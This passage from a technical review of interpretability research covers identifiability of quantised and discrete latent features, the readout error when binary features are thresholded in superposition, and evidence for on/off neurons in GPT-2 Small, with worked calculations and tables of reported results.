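That criterion fails for nonlinear mixing, which can bend the grid as well as rotate it. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) developed a method called Cliff for this case in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*. A neural network learns the map g, and Cliff estimates the density of its outputs by placing a small bell curve on each data point. Jumps in the density then appear as steep slopes, or cliffs. Because such estimates become unreliable with many variables, Cliff uses only single factors and pairs. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms.

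**Entropy of the slope.** For each factor, the method takes the absolute slope of its estimated density, scales it to total 1, and calculates its entropy. The entropy is low if the density changes in only a few places. A cliff parallel to an axis appears as a sharp change in one factor's density, while a diagonal cliff is spread over a wide range. However, the entropy is just as low if two learned factors are copies of each other.

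The term for divergence between conditional slopes discourages duplicate factors. For each pair of factors, the method fixes the second at several values and, for each value, makes a profile of where the density of the first is steep. It compares these profiles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average profile minus the average entropy of the profiles, and is zero if they are all identical. If the two factors are the same, fixing the second at a new value moves the steep part of the first factor's density, which makes the profiles differ.

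The method rescales each factor to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then uses a third term to penalise the divergence between a uniform distribution and the factor's density. Without this term, the network could concentrate a factor's values at a few points, which would make its slopes very sharp but meaningless.

The softened same-sign square shows how these terms differ from the theorem. Each variable alone is uniform, so the first term cannot detect the cut at 0. When B is positive, about 6% of the slope of A's density is at −1, 44% at 0 and 50% at 1. When B is negative, the shares are 50%, 44% and 6%. The cliffs at −1 and 1 are the edges of the data. The theorem requires only that the cliffs be in the same places for both signs of B, and they are, but their heights differ, so the divergence is about 0.3 bits. The second term can therefore penalise the correct axes, although other orientations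 may score worse.

Barin Pacela and colleagues compared Cliff with several other unsupervised methods. IOSS and HFS encourage each factor to have the same range whatever the values of the others. An additive decoder builds an image as a sum of parts, one for each group of factors. The β-VAE is an autoencoder that pushes its learned variables towards a simple distribution.

| Test | Score | Cliff | Other methods |
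|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial factors, nonlinear mixing | Correlation | 94.1 ± 0.9 | IOSS 91.6 ± 0.8 |
| Images of two balls | Rank correlation | 71.1 ± 3.0 | IOSS 60.5 ± 5.6; additive decoder 37.8 ± 3.5 |
| Shapes3D | Disentanglement | 80.3 ± 2.6 | HFS 70.6 ± 4.8; β-VAE 69.7 ± 3.5 |

Each correlation score is the average correlation between the learned factors and the true factors they are matched to, with a maximum of 100. The disentanglement score measures how far each learned factor depends on only one true factor. In the first two tests, the true factors had the kind of jumps the theorem requires. In the artificial test, the entropy term had zero weight, so that success came from the other two terms.

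The Shapes3D images vary in six factors, such as wall colour and object size. Object type is discrete, and the other five take only evenly spaced values, so the theorem's assumptions do not hold. The cliffs come from smoothing those separate values. For this test, Barin Pacela and colleagues also chose the random starting point and the settings by the disentanglement score, which requires knowing the true factors, so only the training is unsupervised. In both image tests, Cliff's lead over the next best method is less than twice the standard error of the difference.

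None of these scores directly measures whether each point is in the correct interval, which is what the theorem guarantees. The theorem allows any rearrangement within an interval, so a perfect solution could have a mediocre correlation. The share of points in the correct interval would be a better test, and it would also be the relevant number for on/off states. Applying Cliff to a language model would also take a lot of computation, because it compares every ordered pair of factors. With 3,072 factors, it would compare 9.4 million pairs for each batch of training data.

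### Latent variables that are themselves discrete

Other theorems assume that the latent variables have separate states. The simplest case has one hidden on/off state and several observed bits, such as binarised neurons, that are independent of each other once the state is known. Two neurons are not enough to determine such a model. The frequencies of their four joint patterns sum to 1, so only three are free, but the model has five unknowns: how often the state is on, and how often each neuron fires in each state. With three neurons, there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns.

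Matching counts do not prove that the solution is unique, but *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a result by Joseph Kruskal about three observed variables to show that the parameters of many such models can be identified. Exceptions include a neuron that fires equally often in both states, and the labels "on" and "off" can always be swapped. The neurons must also be otherwise unrelated, which is hard to satisfy in a network because many features can affect the same neurons.

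Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, allow an unknown nonlinear function f to mix the continuous factors Z. In their model, a discrete variable U selects a group, Z follows a normal distribution within each group, and the observations are X = f(Z) plus noise. The analyst does not see U or know how many groups there are. Kivva and colleagues prove that if f is an invertible network with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, the data determine f and the distribution of Z up to a linear transformation. (A leaky ReLU scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero.) Under slightly stronger assumptions, the data also determine the joint distribution of U and Z, up to order, scale and shift.

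This result extends the normal mixtures used to threshold a single neuron and shares their main weakness. As Kivva and colleagues note, a mixture with enough normal components can approximate any distribution. A skewed, graded factor could therefore appear as several groups, which may not be states even if the theorem identifies them uniquely. Even when the distribution is known, the state of each token can be uncertain because the groups can overlap, as men's and women's heights do.

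In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend this work from a single group label to many discrete variables. They aim to identify the variables, which observations each one affects, and the hierarchy of more abstract concepts above them. Barin Pacela and colleagues remark that researchers have not yet turned these guarantees into realistic methods.

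A model closer to the usual picture of features is a sum of binary factors multiplied by fixed directions:

x = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + b_m w_m

where each b is 0 or 1. Suppose that the only activation vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). One description has features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the second occurs only together with the first. Another has features with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which never occur together. Both fit the data exactly, but they disagree about whether the feature with direction (1, 0) is on when the activation vector is (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder's penalty would favour the second description, but the data do not.

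If the vector (0, 1) also occurs, two binary features can produce the four vectors in only one way, apart from their order. The same holds for any number of features if every on/off combination occurs and each gives a different vector. To find the features, we can rank the vectors by their position along a line angled so that no two tie. The lowest two differ by one feature's direction. We pair up all the vectors that differ by that direction, keep the lower one of each pair, and repeat to find the next feature. The solution is unique unless the model allows a constant offset, in which case on and off can be swapped for any feature.

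The requirement that every combination occurs is the difficult one to meet, because features such as "this text is in French" and "this text is in Korean" rarely occur together. The three-vector example shows what can happen when some combinations are missing.

### Applying the theorem to activations

To justify thresholds in a neural network with the theorem on quantised factors, one would have to argue as follows:

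1. A layer's activation vector is a smooth function of the strengths of its features, which are continuous.
2. The density of these strengths jumps only along a grid with a backbone, and its support is connected.
3. The function from strengths to activations is invertible.
4. An analyst can find a map that turns the jumps in the activations back into a grid.
5. Therefore the analyst's thresholds separate the same tokens as the jumps in the true features do.

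The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is doubtful. If a feature is absent from most tokens and its strength there is exactly zero, most of the probability is on a single value, so the strength has no density. Smoothness is also a problem in networks whose activation functions have kinks. Suppose a feature's strength follows a bell curve centred on zero and passes through a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.1. This squeezes the negative values together, so the density just below zero becomes ten times as high as the density just above it. The density of the activations then has a jump that the feature's density did not have. Kivva and colleagues can allow such kinks because they assume normally distributed groups instead of jumps.

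The jumps might also reflect the dataset, as the two peaks of the code-and-prose neuron do. If an analyst includes only documents above a certain length, any feature that tracks length will have a jump at the cutoff, and the theorem will correctly recover it.

### More features than dimensions

Invertibility is the hardest premise to defend. Under superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no smooth map from features to activations can be invertible. Near any point, a smooth map is approximately linear, and a linear map from 1,000 features to 768 dimensions leaves at least 232 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the activations. In the pentagon with five features in two dimensions, the five feature directions sum to zero, so adding 0.5 to the strength of every feature leaves the activation vector unchanged.

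Sparsity can make the map one-to-one. Suppose at most k features are active on any token and the others are zero. If two different patterns produced the same activation vector, they would differ in at most 2k features, and the directions of those features, weighted by the differences in strength, would have to sum to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. With random directions in 768 dimensions, this condition holds for k up to 384, however many features there are in total. In the pentagon, it holds only for k = 1. If two features can be active, features 1 and 3, each with strength 1, produce the same vector as feature 2 alone with strength 0.62.

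However, sparse features break other assumptions of the theorem. If at most 20 of 1,000 features are active, their strengths lie on a collection of 20-dimensional sheets in a 1,000-dimensional space. These sheets have no volume, so the strengths have no joint density and therefore no jumps in it. The backbone cannot exist either, since it requires a point where all 1,000 features are at their thresholds at once. If the inactive features instead have small, varying strengths, the density exists again, but so do the changes that do not affect the activations.

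To apply the theorem only to tokens on which the same 20 features are active, an analyst would first need to know which features are active on each token, which is what the thresholds were meant to determine. The strengths of those 20 features could have a density, and 768 dimensions are more than enough for them, but any jumps within such a set of tokens would separate weak from strong activity in features that are already on.

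Restricting the strengths to 0 and 1 helps invertibility more than sparsity does. In the pentagon with binary strengths, features 1 and 3 together give a vector of length 0.62 and feature 2 alone gives one of length 1, so the two can be told apart. Of the 32 on/off patterns, only "all off" and "all on" produce the same vector. But the theorem does not apply to binary features because they are discrete, so an analyst would have to rely on the argument for sums of binary factors.

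The theorem is easier to defend for a narrow set of inputs. If an analyst writes prompts that vary in only two properties, such as the length of a list and the size of the numbers in it, the map from these two factors to 768 activations could well be invertible. But the analyst also decides how often each length and size occurs, and could accidentally introduce the jumps that way.

### Steep slopes in finite samples

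Even if all the assumptions about the features were true, an analyst would never observe a jump in the density, because a sample is a finite set of points and any estimate of the density between them involves smoothing. Cliff smooths with bell curves of width 0.1, which turn a jump of height J into a slope of at most about 4.0J. A steady rise of J over a distance of 0.1 becomes a slope of about 3.8J. Telling the two apart would take a narrower curve and many more data points, and even then a steeper rise would be just as hard to distinguish from a jump.

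The difference matters because the theorem holds only for true jumps, while the impossibility results apply to smooth densities however steep they are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect that steep slopes would be enough if there were a limit on how strongly the mixing could stretch the space, but leave the proof to future work. Such a limit would rule out the maps that completely flatten a steep slope. An analyst would then need evidence that the network's own map from features to activations stays within that limit.

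## Reading binary features out of superposition

Identifiability theorems do not cover a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions. But if an analyst knows the direction of every feature, and each feature is either absent or present with strength 1, the analyst can calculate how often a threshold will misclassify a feature. This error rate depends on whether the threshold applies to a neuron or to the activation vector's component along the feature's direction.

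### Neurons and features need different thresholds

Suppose a one-dimensional layer stores two features, the first with direction +1 and the second with direction −1. If at most one is present, the activation is 1, 0 or −1. A threshold at 0.5 detects the first feature and one at −0.5 detects the second, so both thresholds are needed to separate all three cases. If both features are present, they cancel and both look absent, but they seldom occur together if they are rare.

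The idea that features share dimensions, with a nonlinear function to reduce the resulting interference, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The nonlinear function is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that as two features sharing one dimension become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of their variance, while every linear decoder misses at least half.

When a polysemantic neuron is on, its bit doesn't show which of the neuron's properties is present. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Even if it turned on for exactly these four properties, and each occurred on 1% of tokens, only a quarter of the tokens that turn it on would be Korean.

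The opposite problem arises when a layer spreads each feature over many neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and stores 100,000 binary features, each with a random direction of length 1, and 20 features are active on every token. The squares of a direction's 1,000 components sum to 1, so a typical component has size √(1/1,000), or about 0.03. Before any nonlinear function, each neuron's value is the sum of 20 such components. Because these components are small and independent, their sum approximately follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(20/1,000), or about 0.14.

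Turning one feature on typically moves a neuron by 0.03, or 0.2 standard deviations. Even the neuron that the feature affects most moves by less than 0.8 standard deviations. Both shifts are well below the 2 standard deviations needed for two peaks, so every neuron's activation distribution would have a single peak before any ReLU, even though all 100,000 features are perfectly binary.

### Deriving the readout error

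To read a feature from all the neurons at once, the analyst takes the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. If w_i is the direction of feature i and b_i is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, the readout is

r_i = b_i + Σ w_i · w_j

where the sum runs over the other active features. This sum is the interference.

To find its size, we can rotate the space so that w_i points along the first axis. Each dot product w_i · w_j is then just the first component of w_j. For a random direction in d dimensions, that component has mean 0 and variance 1/d. If k features are active, the variances add to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of

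√(k/d)

When a feature is present, only k − 1 others interfere, which makes little difference. With k = 20 and d = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.141, so the readout is about 0 ± 0.14 when the feature is absent and 1 ± 0.14 when it is present. The two groups are 7 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.2 for a typical neuron.

With a cut at 0.5, halfway between the groups, about half of the features that the analyst counts as on would be off. An absent feature exceeds the cut only about twice in 10,000 cases, but 99,980 features are absent, so each token produces about 20 false alarms alongside its 20 true features.

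The best cut has to allow for the rarity of active features. As with a normal mixture, it lies where the two bell curves cross once each is weighted by the size of its group. For m features, that point is

c = ½ + (k/d) ln((m − k)/k)

In the example this gives 0.5 + 0.02 × 8.5, or about 0.67. The cut produces about 0.1 false alarms and 0.2 misses per token. The table shows how the errors change with the number of dimensions.

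| Dimensions | Standard deviation of interference | Errors per token, cut at 0.5 | Best cut | Errors per token, best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.200 | 620 | 0.84 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.141 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.0006 |
| 4,000 | 0.071 | Under 0.000001 | 0.54 | Under 0.000001 |

With 4,000 dimensions, the choice of cut hardly matters. With 1,000, it decides whether the bits are useful.

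Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study the same model with random directions of length close to 1. They prove that as k and m/k grow, errors vanish if the number of dimensions is above

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

and multiply if it is below. For k = 20 and m = 100,000 this gives about 1,050. If the cut has to stay at 0.5, the corresponding figure is about 1,840. The theorem describes a limit, so for only 20 active features these numbers are approximate.

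The best cut also depends on a feature's firing rate. With 1,000 dimensions, it is about 0.56 for a feature present on 5% of tokens and 0.78 for one present on one token in a million. If the firing rate is unknown, an analyst can estimate both it and the cut by fitting a normal mixture to the readouts. In a million tokens, a typical feature would be present on about 200, with readouts 7 standard deviations from the rest. Otsu's method would fail here because the on state is so rare.

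Methods that look for the smallest set of features able to explain the whole activation vector can decode the features with fewer dimensions than thresholding each readout separately. By the formulas Li and colleagues quote for two such methods, the example would need only about 340 to 460 dimensions. However, these methods require the directions of all the features, while thresholding a single readout requires only that feature's direction.

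### When the assumptions fail

When feature directions are random, interference cancels because some active features push the readout up and others push it down. Interference can instead add up if related features have similar directions and tend to occur together. For example, if five active features each have a dot product of 0.2 with an absent one, they add 1 to its readout and it looks present. Training could also produce less interference than random directions would, for example by giving overlapping directions only to features that never occur together.

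The worst case is much worse than the average. If the 20 active features are the ones whose directions overlap most with an absent feature, the absent feature's readout is about 2.4 with 1,000 dimensions and 1.2 with 4,000. Keeping it below 0.5 would take about 23,000 dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if linear readouts have to work for every set of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k². With joint nonlinear decoding, k ln(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. The lower bound for linear readouts also covers binary features classified by a threshold, so thresholding a linear readout does not avoid this growth.

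**Equal strengths** matter because the interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths. If one of the 20 active features has strength 10 and the others have strength 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.34, and a cut at 0.67 gives about 2,600 false alarms. Weak features are missed instead. With the same cut and a standard deviation of 0.14, a feature of strength 0.5 would count as off about 89% of the time it is present.

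The assumption of **known directions** is the least realistic. If an analyst's estimate has a dot product of 0.8 with the true direction, the readout of a present feature falls to 0.8 on average, but the interference stays the same. Even with the best new threshold, about 0.61, errors rise from 0.3 to 2.6 per token. If the estimate lies halfway between two perpendicular feature directions, the readout is 0.71 when either feature is present, so thresholding can't tell them apart and the "or" problem returns.

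The best direction for reading a feature may also differ from the one the network uses to store it. Suppose two features are stored along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading the first feature along its own direction picks up 0.6 of the second. Reading it along (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Garg and colleagues point out that accurate readout only requires each reading direction to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage directions. But (1, −0.75) has a length of 1.25, so in a larger space it would pick up 25% more interference from random features than (1, 0) would.

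### Computing with binary features

Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they store. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) analyse a task they call universal AND, in which a layer computes, for every pair of binary features a and b, whether both are present. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, max(0, a + b − 1), which outputs 1 only if a and b are both 1.

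In their more efficient solution, each neuron sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To find out whether a particular pair is present, one averages all the neurons whose subsets include both features.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5% chance of reading any given feature. A neuron then reads about 50 features, so its bit is on when both features in any of about 1,225 pairs are present. About 25 neurons read both features in a given pair. If both features are present, the average activation of those neurons is at least 1. If only one is present, along with two features from outside the pair, the average is about 0.1. Thresholding the average at 0.5 can therefore detect a pair that no single neuron identifies, and the 10,000 neurons cover all 499,500 pairs.

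The table compares the number of neurons needed for related tasks when only a few features are active at once. It leaves out constants and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

| Task | Neurons needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | log m | Adler and Shavit |
| Compute all pairs of m stored features in one layer, for a separate readout | √m | Hänni and colleagues |
| Run a deep circuit with m binary features per layer | m^(2/3) | Hänni and colleagues |
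| Compute m chosen pairs and store the results in superposition | √m | Adler and Shavit |

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also prove that computing m arbitrary pairs takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. They argue that a network that can perform many different computations needs enough parameters to specify which one it performs. Storage alone has no such limit, so a layer can hold far more features than it can compute.

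Thresholding increases the capacity in these constructions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the nearly quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's networks to thresholding after every stage. Hänni and colleagues' networks keep approximate values and reach about n^1.5 features with n neurons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 neurons could handle 1,000,000 features in Adler and Shavit's networks and 32,000 in Hänni and colleagues'.

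Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For 20 active features out of 100,000, thresholding each feature and then combining the bits takes about 1,050 dimensions, while detecting pairs directly from the activation vector, with one threshold per pair, takes about 2,950. With either method, passing on every result would raise the standard deviation of the interference in 1,000 dimensions to 0.44, because 20 active features form 190 active pairs.

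These theorems describe what networks could do, and many hold only for very large networks. In Hänni and colleagues' proof, the chance that a neuron reads a given feature is (log m)²/√d for m features and d neurons. With natural logarithms and 100,000 features, this formula gives a valid probability only when the layer has at least about 17,600 neurons. They also assume that features are binary and sparse, but say it is plausible that real networks often use features with more than two values.

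### The argument from noise

Digital computers use discrete values partly because rounding stops errors from building up. Suppose a feature has a true value of 0 or 1 and passes through 25 layers, each of which adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so applying a threshold of 0.5 only after the last layer gives the wrong answer 16% of the time. If every layer instead rounds the value to 0 or 1, the chance of an error is less than one in 100,000.

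Superposition also adds noise when a layer passes on its readouts without thresholding them. Suppose a layer reads all 100,000 features in the earlier example and writes each readout along a new random direction. Each of the 99,980 absent features has a small readout, but together they raise the standard deviation of the interference from 0.14 to about 1.4. No threshold could then recover the features. If the layer first sets every readout below 0.67 to zero, only about 20 readouts remain and the interference stays near 0.14. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single MLP layer can make this correction for up to about d^1.5 binary features, and they insert such a layer after each layer of computation.

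This argument supports a real off state more strongly than a single on level. Almost all the interference comes from features that should be at zero, and a network can remove it by blocking small readouts while passing larger ones unchanged. The strengths of active features could still vary and carry information. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah treats intensity as part of what a feature represents, with a stronger feature producing a longer vector in the same direction. Rounding would remove this intensity along with its noise.

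There is also no proof that training finds discrete codes. Hänni and colleagues show that wide networks with random, untrained weights can represent every pairwise AND well enough for an analyst to read it out. The analyst could therefore find an accurate bit that the network has never used. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small trained networks. This evidence is more direct, but it still comes from toy examples. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies universal AND as a toy problem and describes dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in Hänni and colleagues' main construction.

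### Stable regions and plateaus

If a trained network corrects errors, small changes to its activations should have little effect until they cross a boundary. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for such boundaries in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every block adds its output. They moved in small steps between the vectors that two prompts produced after the first layer and measured the change in the final layer.

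For prompts with different meanings, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For three similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

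These stable regions are evidence of learned nonlinearity, but they don't show that individual features are binary. Moving along the path between two prompts changes many features at once, and a jump could occur when one set of graded features starts to outweigh another. The regions also fit poorly with the idea that neurons' bits are the network's basic states, because hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts separated by a single jump.

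A more specific test asks whether networks respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated an early activation vector towards a chosen direction until the change in a late layer passed a set level. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the two components of the rotation, each divided by the amount that reaches the level on its own, they model the boundary as

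xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of the change matters. As p grows, each direction behaves more as if it had its own threshold, and a change that mixes directions has to be larger to have the same effect.

| Directions | Median p in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that contrast in one concept | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.16 |
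| Principal components | 1.97 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |

For concept directions, p stayed above 2 in five other models and under many changes to the procedure. The comparison with random differences is especially useful because those directions come from real activations but don't correspond to any shared concept.

The effect is small, however. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than a single direction to reach the same level, whereas fully independent thresholds would require it to be 41% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect directions hide part of the effect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They also consider other explanations, such as general robustness, or a tendency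 to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones. In preliminary work, a search for directions with high p mostly found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

Even a large p would be evidence only of a threshold between off and on, not of a single on level. Showing that a feature has only two values would also require showing that strengthening it changes little once it is on. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites Lindsey's finding that removing an SAE latent affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it did. Both interventions change the activation by the same amount, so the difference might mean that the response levels off. But it could also occur in a graded network, because removing useful information tends to harm predictions more than exaggerating it does.

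### Directions before thresholds

In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a feature's two states are 0.2 standard deviations apart on a typical neuron but 7 apart along the right direction. An analyst should therefore look for directions first, then choose thresholds on the readouts. Thresholding the neurons first would discard information needed to find those directions.

Finding the directions is the harder step. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) notes that features can be recovered from a representation if few are active at once and their directions are well behaved, but that result applies only when the directions are known. Methods that learn the directions, such as sparse autoencoders, also assume sparsity, so they favour features that are usually off. A clean split between on and off along a learned direction is therefore partly a result of the method. Some properties may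 not correspond to a single direction.

Very rare features may be impossible to find. Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million features found some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. He estimates that there are at least 100 times as many features as the SAE found. Unknown features interfere with the readouts of known ones, but an analyst can still threshold those readouts. The variance of the off group includes this interference, so the analyst can measure the noise without knowing which features cause it.

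## On and off states in individual neurons

If a layer spreads each feature over many neurons, individual neurons should mostly seem to have graded activations, even when the features are binary. A few neurons could still act as switches, and Balogh argues that some in GPT-2 Small do. Balogh's work continues a long line of attempts to describe trained networks by whether each neuron is on or off.

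### Saturated units and extracted rules

Early networks often used sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Baluja (2018) recalls in *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations* that researchers soon noticed that training tended to push these outputs towards 0 or 1. If a unit's output is nearly always close to one of these values, rounding changes it little, so the resulting bit can replace it in a logical rule.

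González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on known logical functions so that the extracted rules could be checked against them. Retraining that pushed units towards their lowest or highest activations made the rules easier to extract, and discretising the activations reduced accuracy only slightly. Since this retraining helped, ordinary training had presumably left many units between the two extremes.

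ReLU activations have no upper limit, so rounding them to on or off is riskier. In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) took trained image classifiers and replaced each activation with 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Images and layers binarised | Continuous | Bits | Bits, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
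| Handwritten digits (MNIST), last layer | 99.1 | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| Photographs (ImageNet), last layer | 56.7 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), last layer | 75.4 | 38.0 | 62.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), all layers | 75.4 | 18.2 | 45.5 |

In the first three rows, retraining changed only the final classifier, so the last column measures how much the bits can predict, while the column before it measures how well the existing network works with them. The two differ widely for CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because a bit of 1 can be much larger or smaller than the activation it replaces. But even the retrained classifier lost 13 percentage points, so the sizes of the activations carried information that the bits did not.

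In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) built decision trees from the on/off patterns of ReLU networks with up to ten hidden layers. In networks with 100 neurons per layer, nearly every one of 55,000 training images had its own pattern in the first layer. In the last few layers of the deeper networks, the images of a class shared only one or two patterns. Trees built from the deeper layers classified new images about as accurately as the network did, and each had fewer splits than its layer had neurons. Trees for the first layer needed over 4,000 splits for digits and over 8,000 for pictures of clothing.

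The deep layers' patterns are simple because the network sorts images into ten classes and has mostly done so by those layers. A language model has no such small set of classes to sort its inputs into. The trees also used the class labels, so they show that the bits separate known classes, not that anyone could discover the states without labels.

### Neuron 2123 and its seven counterparts

Balogh starts from how far an MLP layer departs from a linear map. For each token, the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small receives a vector x and produces a vector y. Balogh finds the linear map that best predicts y from x over many tokens, and computes what it misses:

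δ = y − (Wx + b)

The length of δ measures how nonlinear the layer is on that token. Balogh calls the quarter of tokens with the shortest δ "linear" and the 5% with the longest "highly nonlinear".

Balogh then compares how often each of the layer's 3,072 neurons is on, meaning above 0.1, for linear and highly nonlinear tokens. Across 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, neuron 2123 was on for 0.4% of linear tokens and 80.7% of highly nonlinear ones. The seven neurons that changed most in the opposite direction were on for 75% to 99% of linear tokens and 16% to 26% of highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls these seven "default-on" and neuron 2123 the "exception handler".

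The central result comes from counting how many of the seven are on for each token:

| Default-on neurons that are on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Average length of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
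| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Balogh interprets this as a routing system in which binary states determine which tokens get nonlinear processing, while the signals being processed remain continuous. The layer does little more than a linear map would when all seven neurons agree, but does substantial nonlinear computation when they don't. Balogh suggests that training favours binary states because they survive noise from superposition.

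### How exclusive the neurons are

Balogh also reports that neuron 2123 is 93% to 98% "mutually exclusive" with each of the seven, and calls this a hard if/else rule. Exclusivity is the share of tokens with only one of the two neurons on, among tokens with at least one on. For neurons 2123 and 2, it is 95.7%.

That number would be high even without an if/else rule, because the two neurons have very different firing rates. Neuron 2123 is on for 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 for 78.3%. If they were independent, both would be on for 8.8% of tokens and at least one for 80.8%, which gives an exclusivity of 89%. Even if neuron 2123 were on only when neuron 2 was, the opposite of an if/else rule, exclusivity would be 86%.

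Neuron 2 is on for 78% of all tokens, but for only about 32% of the tokens where neuron 2123 is on. This is a strong relation, but under a hard if/else rule the second figure would be 0%. For the other six neurons, that figure ranges from about 15% to 40%.

### Five cuts

Balogh chose the threshold of 0.1 by hand and then tried four others. The range in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between neuron 2123's firing rate on tokens where none of the seven neurons are on and its rate on tokens where all seven are on. The column for independent neurons is calculated from the firing rates.

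| Cut | Neuron 2123 on | Default-on neurons on (average) | Exclusivity | Exclusivity if independent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% | 94.1% | 87% | 96.4 |
| 0.05 | 12.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% | 88% | 95.9 |
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 89% | 94.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 50.9% | 98.5% | 93% | 66.3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 23.4% | 99.3% | 95% | 23.0 |

At every threshold, neuron 2123 is on less often as more of the seven neurons are on. Balogh concludes that the choice of threshold is not critical. This is true for the direction of the relation, but the direction would also stay the same if the neurons were correlated and had graded activations rather than on and off states.

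The same firing rates show roughly how the activations are distributed. The average default-on neuron exceeds 0.05 on 77.2% of tokens and 0.1 on 74.5%, so 2.7% of its activations lie between those values, a density of 5.4% of tokens per 0.1 of activation. The density is 5.0% between 0.01 and 0.05, 5.9% between 0.1 and 0.5, and 5.5% between 0.5 and 1. It is therefore almost level from 0.01 to 1, with no gap at or near 0.1. Averaging over seven neurons could hide gaps that fall in different places, but it would not hide a gap that all seven share.

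Neuron 2123 is a better candidate for having two groups. The share of tokens per 0.1 of activation falls steadily from 2.3% just above 0.01 to 0.3% between 0.5 and 1, yet 6.2% of tokens lie above 1. Those tokens could form a second group or a long tail. Either way, a threshold of 0.1 falls where the lower group is still thinning out, not in the sparse range between 0.5 and 1.

### A graded model of the same pattern

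The relation between neuron 2123 and the other seven could arise without any switch. Suppose tokens differ in some graded quantity that follows a bell curve, such as how unusual the context is. This quantity has a correlation of 0.97 with the input to neuron 2123 and −0.65 with the input to each of the other seven, whose remaining variation is independent noise. The thresholds give neuron 2123 a firing rate of 11.3% and the others 74.5%, as in GPT-2 Small.

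| Default-on neurons that are on | Neuron 2123 on, GPT-2 Small | Neuron 2123 on, graded model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 91% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 52% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 28% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 12% |
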